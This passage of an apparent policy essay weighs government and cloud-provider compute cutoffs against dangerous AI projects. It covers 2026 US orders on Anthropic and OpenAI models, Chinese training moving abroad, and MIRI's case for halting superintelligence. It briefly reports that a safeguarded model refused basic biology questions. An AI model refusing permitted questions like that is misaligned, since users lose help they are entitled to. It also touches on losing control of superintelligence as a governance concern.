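On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreigners, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

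*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the US order limiting foreign access to Anthropic's top-tier models as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the legal authority was plausible, though it is unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Anthropic maintained that the weakness was narrow and that other companies' public models could find the same minor flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026).

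On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to approved partners before any wider release. OpenAI agreed, and released the model to around 20 companies the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the limit "bad news". The Information reports that he told staff that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. The government approved a broad launch about two weeks later.

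Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI had this threat in mind when it complied. The timing is consistent with that account, which also fits Drezner's pattern. Anthropic refused a request, was penalized and came to terms within three weeks, while OpenAI complied when asked. A list of export orders against AI models would not show OpenAI's restraint.

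Evidence from two companies is weak, however. OpenAI presented its decision as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government. A June 2 presidential order had already asked companies to submit powerful models for voluntary testing before release, so OpenAI might have agreed without seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is also a critic of the administration, and its article is mainly an argument for Congress to limit the president's power over AI.

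Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others responded by proposing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the techniques that get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic announced the proposal in its *Newsroom* alongside Fable 5's return. If the government adopted such a scale, developers would have a better idea of which weaknesses could lead to another order.

### What carries over to compute

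The order showed that the government can act against a leading American developer within days. That should raise other developers' estimates of p for a compute cutoff, even though the government would need a different legal power to impose one. The order also showed that a compute provider may be the first to report a dangerous customer. Amazon had access to the model and the staff to test it, so a developer that rents compute from a large AI company has reason to expect that company to scrutinize it.

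OpenAI's response is much weaker evidence of whether a developer would abandon a project. OpenAI delayed a wide launch by about two weeks, giving up little compared with the value of the model, to avoid a large expected loss. A developer facing a compute cutoff might have to give up the whole project, and only a marginal actor would do that. Anthropic also kept its chips, staff and model weights throughout, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that restrictions just before release do not slow the development of stronger models.

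Enforcement was easy because Anthropic cooperated. It disabled the models itself and asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke customers' access, so the case doesn't show how the government would deal with a developer that refused.

The reason for the order remained unclear, which made the signal harder to read. The Pentagon had been in dispute with Anthropic since the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* records the theories that Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean company without permission and that the order continued the old dispute. Some observers will therefore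 have concluded that developers should avoid quarrelling with the administration, a lesson that does nothing to make AI safer.

The government has since done little to clear this up. It reportedly finished a framework for reviewing powerful models in August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in October that the framework was still unpublished. A developer that cannot learn the rules may become cautious about everything or decide that good behaviour will not protect it.

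Lifting a cutoff promptly also sends a signal to other developers. Miller (2019) argues that nuclear sanctions remain useful only if relief is prompt and meaningful once the other side makes a deal. Similarly, a developer has little reason to fix a dangerous project if it will lose its compute anyway. The government lifted the June order soon after Anthropic added the safeguards. The safeguards had drawbacks, however. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users found the model refusing basic biology questions and handling fewer coding tasks.

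Washington sent foreign governments and customers a message it probably did not intend. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if the government could switch it off. An order to cut off compute could have the same effect on customers of American data centres, and some developers would relocate rather than give up.

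### When a cutoff looks weak

If a developer loses its compute but is back at work within weeks, others may conclude that they have little to fear. Whether this undermines deterrence depends on what they believed before. Suppose the start-up with an expected gain of $20 million originally sees a 10% chance of a cutoff that would cost it $100 million. Its expected loss is $10 million, so it goes ahead. It then sees the authorities cut off another developer and raises its estimate of the chance of a cutoff to 40%. If the other developer suffers as badly as the start-up expected, the start-up's expected loss rises to $40 million and it gives up.

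Now suppose the other developer recovers quickly, and the start-up lowers its estimate of C to $30 million. Its expected loss is then $12 million, slightly more than before it saw any cutoff, and it still goes ahead. If it had already put p at 40%, however, the quick recovery would have reduced its expected loss from $40 million to $12 million, and it would no longer have been deterred. A weak cutoff therefore harms deterrence most when people already believed the threat. The first cutoff ever imposed may strengthen deterrence even if its target soon recovers, because it shows that the authorities will act.

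A rich company with contracts at four providers can replace its chips much faster than a start-up with one provider, so the start-up can learn little about its own prospects from the company's recovery. A threat that nobody carries out also weakens deterrence, because it gives developers a reason to lower p without any evidence that C is high.

False assurance may be the more serious danger. Governments sometimes impose sanctions mainly to satisfy public anger. An essay in Cato Unbound gives the example of the mild American sanctions on China after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, which informed officials did not expect to change Chinese policy. A government could cut off a notorious AI project's compute for the same reason, and voters and ministers might then think the danger had passed while the developer was signing a contract elsewhere. Bostrom warns that badly designed restrictions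 can produce "safety theater", in which paperwork crowds out real work on risk. A restriction that comes too early and seems pointless can also make people less willing to accept a necessary one later.

Success at deterring marginal actors can mislead officials too. In the first version of the many-actor example, fifteen of the 21 projects disappear, but more than half of the original risk remains, mostly from the determined actor. Officials can guard against complacency by saying from the start that they expect a determined developer to resume, roughly when, and what they intend to have finished by then. People would then have less reason to treat the resumption as a defeat, and could judge the government by whether it had finished what it planned.

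## Moving a project to less visible infrastructure

A developer that loses its compute may resume work where fewer people can watch it. Displacement, the move of a project to other infrastructure after a cutoff, is the main way a cutoff can backfire. The authorities gain some months, but they may be less able to stop the project later by other means.

### What a provider knows about its customer

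A company that rents out chips can monitor their use more closely than one that sells them, as Heim and Egan (2023) noted in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department. Once an exporter has shipped a chip, it cannot see who uses it or for what, and it cannot switch the chip off. A cloud provider can check a customer's identity as often as it likes, and it meters each customer's compute use for billing.

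These records are quite informative about a frontier project, because few other activities need tens of thousands of AI chips for months. A sudden rise in use suggests that a large training run has begun, and a fall may mean it has ended or failed.

But billing records don't show what a model is for, and the account may not be in the real user's name. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite reports that people linked to China have rented compute through intermediaries. The authorities also gain little from what a provider knows unless the provider shares it, and American cloud companies still have no general duty to verify their customers. A cutoff may therefore destroy much less visibility than a cooperating provider could offer.

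When a customer leaves, the provider's records can still help investigators estimate how far the project had got, but they go out of date as soon as the developer starts work elsewhere. The provider also can no longer cut the customer off later, at a time when it would disrupt the project more. Heim and Egan gave the option of cutting customers off later a lot of weight in 2023, when they advised against barring all Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American compute. They argued that the United States could end such rentals quickly if a serious danger appeared, and that a blanket ban would encourage China to build its own capacity and send other business to less regulated countries.

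### Where the project can go

How much the authorities lose depends on where the project moves. If the developer switches to another large provider that checks its customers equally well and shares what it finds, the authorities lose almost nothing and still benefit from the delay. If it moves to a provider with weaker checks, or to a country whose government shares little, they may still learn about the project, but later and in less detail. The worst case is a move to computing capacity outside their control, such as machines that the developer owns abroad or that a rival government controls. The authorities may know that the data center exists, but they can't compel its operators to answer questions or follow orders.

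A developer that mainly wants cheap chips will probably go to another big provider, but one that expects to lose its compute again has a reason to pay more for machines that nobody can take away. The projects that most need monitoring are therefore the most likely to become hidden.

Restrictions on one way of getting compute also affect demand for others. Tang and Tran expect tighter cloud rules to push some customers towards buying hardware, which could increase smuggling, and others towards providers outside the United States. If chips become easier to buy, demand for rented ones may fall.

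### How Chinese companies came to rent abroad

Chinese AI developers are the largest current case of displacement. From 2022 the United States barred them from buying the best American chips, but its rules did not cover renting chips, so a Chinese company could legally use the same ones in somebody else's data centre in Malaysia.

Huxiu's *China's Great AI Migration* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, describes how Chinese developers moved AI training abroad. In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, where their employer had rented about 300 servers. They carried 80 terabytes of training data on 60 hard drives because sending it over the internet might have taken months. They planned to bring back only the finished weights, a few hundred gigabytes. Later, engineers could stay in China and log in remotely. Developers did the heaviest training abroad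 and ran the finished models for Chinese users on machines in China.

Data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, grew from 10 megawatts of operating computing equipment in 2021 to more than 900 by the end of 2025. A subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented 2,304 Nvidia chips in northern Norway. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that by the end of 2026 Chinese companies would have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100 chips, three quarters of them in Southeast Asia. It thought such access could make up about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

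The chip ban led Chinese projects to move out of Chinese data centres and rent American chips in foreign ones, where Washington could in principle watch them more easily. But the US government seems to have known rather little about this renting. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese firms rented chips overseas in August 2026. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a very capable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

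### The remote-access rule

The US government restricted the renting of compute in stages. In May 2026 the Commerce Department reminded exporters that they needed a licence to sell advanced chips to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports an estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips had reached these subsidiaries in the previous year. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

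By early November, Chinese companies expected a wider restriction and were hurrying to secure Nvidia capacity overseas, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). Huxiu reports that on November 4 Oracle abandoned a five-year deal, worth roughly $7 billion, to lease about 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia to Tencent after US officials objected. Because Oracle is an American company, officials could find out about the order and stop it before Tencent had trained anything on the chips.

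The department's Bureau of Industry and Security filed the remote-access rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing chip controls.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure that combines the speed of all the chips. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule counts data centres together if they are linked closely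 enough to work as one. The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for another purpose and later switches to serving such customers.

Huxiu puts the threshold at about 750 H100 chips, which is very low for frontier training. By one estimate, 60,000 of these chips take 90 days to perform 10^26 operations, so 750 would take nearly 20 years.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This mainly threatens their supply of new American chips, so it should work well on operators that want to keep expanding with Nvidia hardware and less well on those content with the machines they have.

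The second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need these licences if they file monthly reports, and recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are also exempt (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The government is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may still change the details.

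The US Commerce Department backed up the rule within days. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, on November 23 it added seven Southeast Asian firms to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

### The turn to Huawei

The rule affected Chinese companies almost at once. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on November 18 that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of Tencent's next models. Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million lease on chips in Indonesia that it had meant to use for its next flagship model. Lenders froze funding for some data centre projects in the region.

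Lau also said that in the long run all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips. Most attention has gone to Huawei. Washington and the American AI companies have moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and unauthorised copying of models in the same month, and Parekh calls Huawei the centre of what remains. Huxiu names four inland computing hubs that already have clusters of Huawei's Ascend chips. One of them, Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, has plans for 800 megawatts, and builders delivered the first 120 megawatts in a year.

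The rule deserves only limited credit or blame for this, because in early December it had been in force for barely two weeks, and the move to domestic chips was well under way before it. DeepSeek kept its main training in China while its competitors rented abroad, and it had Huawei engineers working at its headquarters in 2025. Beijing had also been limiting purchases of foreign chips. Tang and Tran argued in February that allowing China to buy Nvidia's H200 chips would not change its drive for self-sufficiency. If they are right, refusing access may not speed up that drive much either.

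The move is also slow and difficult. DeepSeek's attempt to train a reasoning model on Ascend chips in 2025 ran into unstable hardware, immature software and slow connections between chips, and the company repeatedly postponed the release. It later used about 1,000 Ascend chips to post-train its V4-Pro model, that is, to refine it after its main training. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that people in the industry expect some short-term disruption to China's chip supply. The size of the disruption depends on how strictly Washington enforces the rule and whether Chinese factories can make enough chips.

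In Rhodium Group's scenarios, strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, together with an end to H200 sales, would leave the United States with twelve times as much AI compute as Chinese firms in 2027, instead of six times. By 2030 the ratio would rise to 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly but fall to 5 if it grows quickly. In the second case, the United States would have a larger lead for a few years, but China would then have much more compute than today, nearly all of it out of Washington's sight.

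For anyone worried about a specific dangerous project, that loss of visibility matters more than the ratio. Huawei will know a good deal about what its customers are training, but it will not tell American officials. The Chinese government can find out whatever it wants. Whether this makes the world less safe depends partly on whether the Chinese government would act on a warning sign, and partly on whether American officials would have noticed the same sign in Johor. The August review makes me doubt that they would have noticed it reliably.

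### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

A provider acting alone can also displace a customer, as Microsoft did in 2025. In August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's electronic surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

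By then the unit had apparently moved its data. The Guardian reported that the unit took up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Amazon had the same technical means of observing its customers as Microsoft, but it had not announced that it would object to such use. If the transfer went ahead, the project may therefore have become less exposed to another cutoff.

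The case concerned stored recordings, which are much easier to move than a training run on thousands of matching chips. But it shows that a provider can have a customer's billing records without understanding what they mean, as Microsoft did until journalists explained them. The customer also had plenty of time to leave in the seven weeks between the article and the cutoff, so Microsoft withdrew its support for the surveillance without delaying it much, if at all.

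### Iraq's reactor and displaced crime

Neither of these cases is old or public enough to show what a displaced project eventually does. The history of nuclear weapons offers a darker and better documented case. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. International inspectors had access to the site, and French technicians worked there. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to reassess the strike in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011).

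Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack had mixed effects. Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option before the strike, but it only began a dedicated weapons programme afterwards, in secret. It had to enrich uranium, which was harder and slower than using a reactor, and it ran the work very inefficiently. Even so, ten years later it was on the verge of being able to build a bomb. Other governments did not grasp the size of the programme until inspectors went in after the 1991 Gulf War, which was fought over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

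The strike delayed Iraq on the reactor route, but it also produced a more determined effort that outsiders could not see. The programme stopped largely because of luck. A compute cutoff is much milder than an air raid, and a private developer is less likely than a dictator to respond by multiplying its effort. Historians disagree about how far Iraq would have gone without the attack. The comparison fits best where a government sees the cutoff as a hostile act, as Beijing does when it calls the remote-access rule "economic coercion".

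Research is more encouraging on whether burglars move to the next district when a city puts better locks or cameras in one. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures in a 2009 article in the journal *Criminology*. Of 574 observations, 26% showed displacement to other places, times, targets or methods, and 27% showed the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the area or target that the measure covered. In the 13 studies that allowed a full comparison, any crime that moved to other places tended to be less than the crime prevented.

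These results suggest that people often give up when their preferred opportunity disappears. But most of the results concern offenders who take easy chances, who are more like marginal AI developers than determined ones. Evaluators also look mainly at nearby streets and recorded offences, so they can miss crime that moves far away or out of police view, which is the kind of displacement that matters for compute cutoffs. A fall in burglaries is a success even if a quarter of the burglars go elsewhere, but with dangerous AI, the one developer that moves might account for most of the risk.

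I expect marginal AI developers to behave more like the burglars and determined ones more like Iraq. If so, displacement is mostly a problem with determined developers. Delay is also the main benefit of cutting them off, so it has to be weighed against the risk of displacement.

### A break-even test

Suppose the project in the running example has a 50% chance, v, of being stopped later by other means, such as a court order or a staff member's disclosure, if it stays where it is. If the developer moves it after a cutoff, this chance becomes h. Harm occurs only if nobody stops the project and the defences are not ready when it finishes.

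Under the head-start formula, a six-month delay lowers the chance that the defences are late from 60% to 43%. The risk of harm is 0.5 × 60%, or 30%, without the cutoff and (1 − h) × 43% with it, where h is the chance of stopping the project after the move. These risks are equal when h is about 30%, so the cutoff lowers the total risk if h is higher than that and raises it if h is lower.

In general, the cutoff lowers the risk when

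h > 1 − (1 − v)e^(μd)

where d is the delay in months and μ is the monthly rate at which defenders finish their work, here 1/18. The table gives the lowest value of h at which the cutoff still breaks even.

| Chance of stopping the project if it stays (v) | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | cutoff always helps | cutoff always helps |
| 50% | 41% | 30% | 3% |
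| 70% | 65% | 58% | 42% |
| 90% | 88% | 86% | 81% |

The authorities lose little by pushing a project onto less visible infrastructure if they had little chance of stopping it anyway, but if they were very likely to stop it, almost any loss of visibility outweighs a six-month delay. A cutoff therefore makes most sense where oversight is already poor. Officials who are closely watching a project and have the legal power to end it should be reluctant to cut off its compute.

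The authorities will not know in advance where the developer will go, so h has to be an average over the possible destinations. Suppose the chance of stopping the developer is 50% at an equally visible provider, 30% at a less visible one and 10% somewhere beyond their reach. If they assign these destinations probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the average is 32%, and the cutoff helps very slightly. If the probabilities are instead 30%, 30% and 40%, the average is 28%, and the cutoff does slightly more harm than good.

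The calculation assumes that stopping the project and finishing the defences are statistically independent, which is doubtful because a capable government may be good at both. Defenders may also prepare faster for a project they can observe, in which case the move also slows the defences and the true break-even point is higher than 30%.

The delay also gives investigators more time, which counts in the cutoff's favor. If the cutoff comes in month 6, the project is exposed for twelve more months instead of six. A 50% chance over six months is about 11% a month, while reaching 30% over twelve months takes only 3% a month. The authorities could therefore be less than a third as effective against the hidden project each month and still break even, provided their search doesn't stall.

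### Very large sites are hard to hide

The main reason to think h might stay high is that a frontier project needs a very big building. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay that favours an international halt to AI development, points out that each AI chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much as a small city. It needs large transmission lines, which are nearly always above ground, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect.

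Putting the site inside a mountain would not keep it hidden. The essay's example is the Cheyenne Mountain military complex in Colorado, whose diesel generators could probably run about 10,000 advanced chips. Continuous training on that many chips would need roughly one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would need twenty trucks a day. The essay concludes that governments could probably find every relevant data centre as long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips to train.

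A large data centre is hard to hide, but its use is much easier to conceal. Chinese companies openly discuss an 800-megawatt site at Ulanqab, for example. From outside, though, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one answering shoppers' questions. Inspectors could tell the difference if they were let in. A court can order access to a domestic site, but access to a foreign one requires the consent of the host government, which may itself want the model.

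If the authorities target a fixed level of capability, the size of the site also helps them for only a limited time, because the same task will need fewer and fewer chips. The essay acknowledges this and gives it as a reason for governments to begin tracking chips soon. The argument is much stronger for a frontier target, because the leading developers keep building bigger sites.

### Watching, limiting or warning first

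A provider that suspects a customer has options besides closing the account or doing nothing. It can keep serving the customer and report what it sees, limit the customer's compute, or tell the authorities before it acts. The table applies the same arithmetic to some of these options, using invented figures for the changes in the chance of stopping the project and for the two-month delay from a partial limit.

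| Choice | Chance of stopping the project later | Delay | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 50% | none | 30% |
| Cutoff, project stays equally visible | 50% | 6 months | 21% |
| Cutoff, project becomes less visible | 30% | 6 months | 30% |
| Cutoff, project goes beyond reach | 10% | 6 months | 39% |
| Quiet monitoring | 60% | none | 24% |
| Partial limit, customer stays | 50% | 2 months | 27% |
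| Monitoring and a partial limit | 60% | 2 months | 21% |

On these figures, monitoring a project more closely while slowing it a little does as well as a cutoff that works perfectly, and much better than one that causes the developer to leave. The authorities can also switch from monitoring to a cutoff later, but they can't easily go back to monitoring once the developer has left.

Heim and Egan proposed that providers verify the identity of customers above a high compute threshold and cut off only named organisations of concern. For smaller users, providers would give the government regional totals every six months so that it could notice unusual growth. Since providers already collect these figures for billing, Heim and Egan did not think the scheme would require any new loss of privacy.

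Monitoring reduces risk only if somebody can act on what it reveals. Officials who lack the legal power to stop a domestic training run might only be able to watch the developer finish it. The provider also has a financial reason to keep judging that the evidence against a paying customer is not yet strong enough. Monitoring on any substantial scale also cannot stay secret for long. Tang and Tran warn that stricter checks on customers can encourage countries to rely on their own compute, and that each added condition may shorten the period in which American firms have any influence. If customers leave because a provider monitors them, the authorities can no longer see their projects and have not delayed them.

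Partial limits work best when customers still find it worthwhile to stay. Tang and Tran describe a "tiered cloud", in which providers would reserve the newest chips for closely screened customers and rent older ones more freely. The remote-access rule is technically a partial limit, because Chinese companies can still rent below its 750-chip threshold, but that is too few chips to give a frontier developer a reason to stay. The Commerce Department could soften the rule by granting licences in exchange for close supervision.

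Rhodium Group considers a similar arrangement for all of China, a deal that would channel Chinese compute rentals through the big American cloud companies, where Washington could see most of them. Under the deal, the American advantage would fall from a peak of seven times China's compute in 2027 to three or five times by 2030. The deal should appeal more to someone who fears a hidden Chinese project than to someone who mainly wants the United States to stay ahead.

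Warning the authorities before cutting off compute shortens the delay but may raise the chance of stopping the project after it moves. Officials can ask other providers to refuse the customer, preserve records and begin preparing a court order while they still know where the developer is. If the provider in the running example waits from month 6 to month 7 for this, and replacement chips are unavailable for a year, the delay falls from six months to five. Raising h from 30% to about 34% would be enough to make up for the lost month. Good preparation could plausibly achieve that, but it would be wrong to wait if the developer might finish and copy the weights in the meantime.

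A warning about a dangerous project has to stay private, or the project may have time to move. Amazon could telephone officials about Anthropic's model in June without giving customers time to prepare. But Unit 8200 could read about its own case in a newspaper, and Chinese companies spent early November signing leases because Congress and the Commerce Department had been discussing the restriction in public for months. Governments that make rules openly can't avoid giving some notice, but a provider that discovers a dangerous project can avoid it if it knows in advance whom to call.

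## The view that only a near-certain stop matters

Some of the people most worried about AI think that delaying a dangerous project by a few months achieves almost nothing. In its strictest form, their view is that a measure matters only if it is nearly certain to stop every developer in the world from finishing the project for as long as necessary. Most of the premises come from people at MIRI, who worry mainly about humans losing control of superintelligence, though they generally don't go as far as the strict conclusion.

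### The argument

The argument starts from the claim that failure would be irreversible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that if someone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth will most likely die. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one, so the first attempt has to succeed.

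It also doesn't matter who makes the attempt. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the book's claim applies to any builder using "anything remotely like current techniques", so a policy that stops nine developers still fails if a tenth succeeds.

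The next premise is that the safety work will take decades. Researchers took more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky thought making superintelligence safe could reasonably take at least half as long. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, also says the work could take decades. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a possible treaty, MIRI's Aaron Scher objected to plans for American companies to race ahead of China because such plans would leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

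Finally, the strict view holds only if partial measures are useless or harmful, perhaps because they create a false sense of safety or use up the political will for a real stop. Yudkowsky comes close to making the first argument. His article responded to an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He did not sign it, because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote that people who react sensibly to the danger deserve to hear how bad things are and "not be told that a six-month moratorium is going to fix it".

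If all of this is right, cutting off one developer's compute for six months is at best a distraction.

### What a near-certain stop would require

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) distinguishes an "off switch", the ability to stop AI development, from a "halt", the moratorium that might follow. Governments could agree to build the off switch while still disagreeing about whether they will ever need it.

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full agreement for a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. Inspectors would monitor the large data centres, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips anywhere else. On Heim and colleagues' assumptions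 about chip speed, 16 H100s would need about nine years to reach the limit.

Better algorithms would let people do more with a limited supply of chips, so the coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. It would put export controls on countries that stayed outside and could impose sanctions on anyone who tried to build superintelligence anyway. Yudkowsky's article goes further and accepts air strikes on a rogue data centre, even at some risk of nuclear war. The restrictions would last until the danger had passed, which might mean waiting for alignment researchers to build a record of several years' success.

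A cruder alternative is to stop making AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) points out that few factories can produce the most advanced chips and that rival governments could easily check whether these factories had closed. If they closed soon enough, that alone might delay dangerous AI by decades. But the paper also forecasts that the world's AI compute will grow tenfold in two years, so the plan becomes less effective the longer governments wait.

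Even MIRI's full treaty would not be a near-certain stop. Scher and colleagues accept that it might fail because of a country outside it or a secret project run by a member country, and they say it is hard to predict how well enforcement would work. Anyone who rejects every measure that might only delay superintelligence would therefore have to reject the treaty too. Scher and colleagues also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

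### Irreversible harm and the number of developers

Small changes in the probability of an outcome matter more when the outcome is irreversible. Lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million of today's eight billion people in expectation. Even if a six-month delay did nothing to prevent the disaster, everyone would live six months longer, a total of four billion years of life. Irreversibility does rule out releasing a superintelligence and correcting its faults afterwards, so researchers must do the useful work before the project finishes.

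The premise also doesn't cover every danger that a cutoff might address. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive terrorists' misuse of AI, and even wars that AI provokes, though these might be terrible. Defenders can learn from a first cyberattack, so the case for adaptation buffers still holds for that kind of danger.

Yudkowsky's own precedent for military action, Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor, at most delayed an Iraqi bomb. He argued that without the attack, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons by the time it invaded Kuwait. Braut-Hegghammer's research makes this doubtful, because Iraq began its dedicated weapons programme only after the attack. But if Yudkowsky is right, the attack was worthwhile even though it didn't end Iraq's nuclear ambitions, because it left Iraq without a bomb during a war that nobody had foreseen.

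The claim that one success is enough is stronger, but its strength depends on the number of capable developers. Suppose ten projects each have an even chance of building a superintelligence within some period. The probability that at least one succeeds is 99.9%, and stopping five of them lowers it only to 97%. If there are only two projects, stopping one lowers the probability from 75% to 50%. Partial measures are therefore much more useful while few developers can do the dangerous work.

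Sceptics of compute controls have made the same point by comparing chips to pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that criminals turn into methamphetamine. Governments restrict its sale, but some always gets through, and with AI a single leak might be fatal. The comparison works only if a few leaked chips are enough to build the dangerous system. As long as building it costs billions, a developer that evades the controls on a small scale can't finish. Better algorithms will eventually make small-scale evasion enough. For a cutoff aimed at one developer, an equally reckless competitor close behind is a more immediate problem.

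### When the response takes thirty years

The head-start formula shows why the time needed for safety work matters so much. Defences that take 18 months on average gain 17 percentage points from the six-month cutoff. If the necessary response instead takes 30 years, or 360 months, μ is 1/360. The developer still takes 12 months on average, so the chance that the response comes first without a cutoff is

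(1/360) / (1/360 + 1/12) = 1/31

or 3.2%. The cutoff adds

(30/31)(1 − e^(−6/360))

which is 1.6 percentage points, and raises the chance to 4.8%.

| Average time the response takes | Chance it comes first with no delay | With a 6-month delay | With a 5-year delay | With a 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 40% | 57% | 98% | over 99% |
| 5 years | 17% | 25% | 69% | 98% |
| 10 years | 9% | 14% | 45% | 88% |
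| 30 years | 3% | 5% | 18% | 50% |

If the response takes 30 years on average, it needs a delay of about 20 years to have an even chance of coming first. The strict view is right on this point, because no plausible cutoff of a single developer lasts nearly that long.

The estimate of 30 years is the weak point. Yudkowsky got it by analogy with the history of AI, and for most of that history a small number of researchers worked with slow computers. A much larger effort might go faster, or it might go slower if researchers cannot tell which solutions are wrong until they try them on a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues are less definite. They want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and they think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

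AI companies hope to finish alignment research sooner by having AI systems do it. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while systems strong enough to solve it may already be too dangerous to trust. I think that is a good reason not to rely on a quick solution, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

The uncertainty favours delay. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the response takes 30 years on average and a 20% chance that it takes 18 months. The expected gain from the six-month cutoff is

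0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 17

or about 4.7 percentage points. Nearly three quarters of that gain comes from the possibility that this person considers unlikely. To justify ignoring short delays, someone would have to be very confident that the work is slow.

The formula makes short delays look more valuable by assuming a constant rate of success, which implies a small chance of a solution in the first few months. If researchers had to complete 20 years of work in a fixed order before anything was safe, six extra months would add nothing on their own.

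### Whether a delay can lead to a lasting stop

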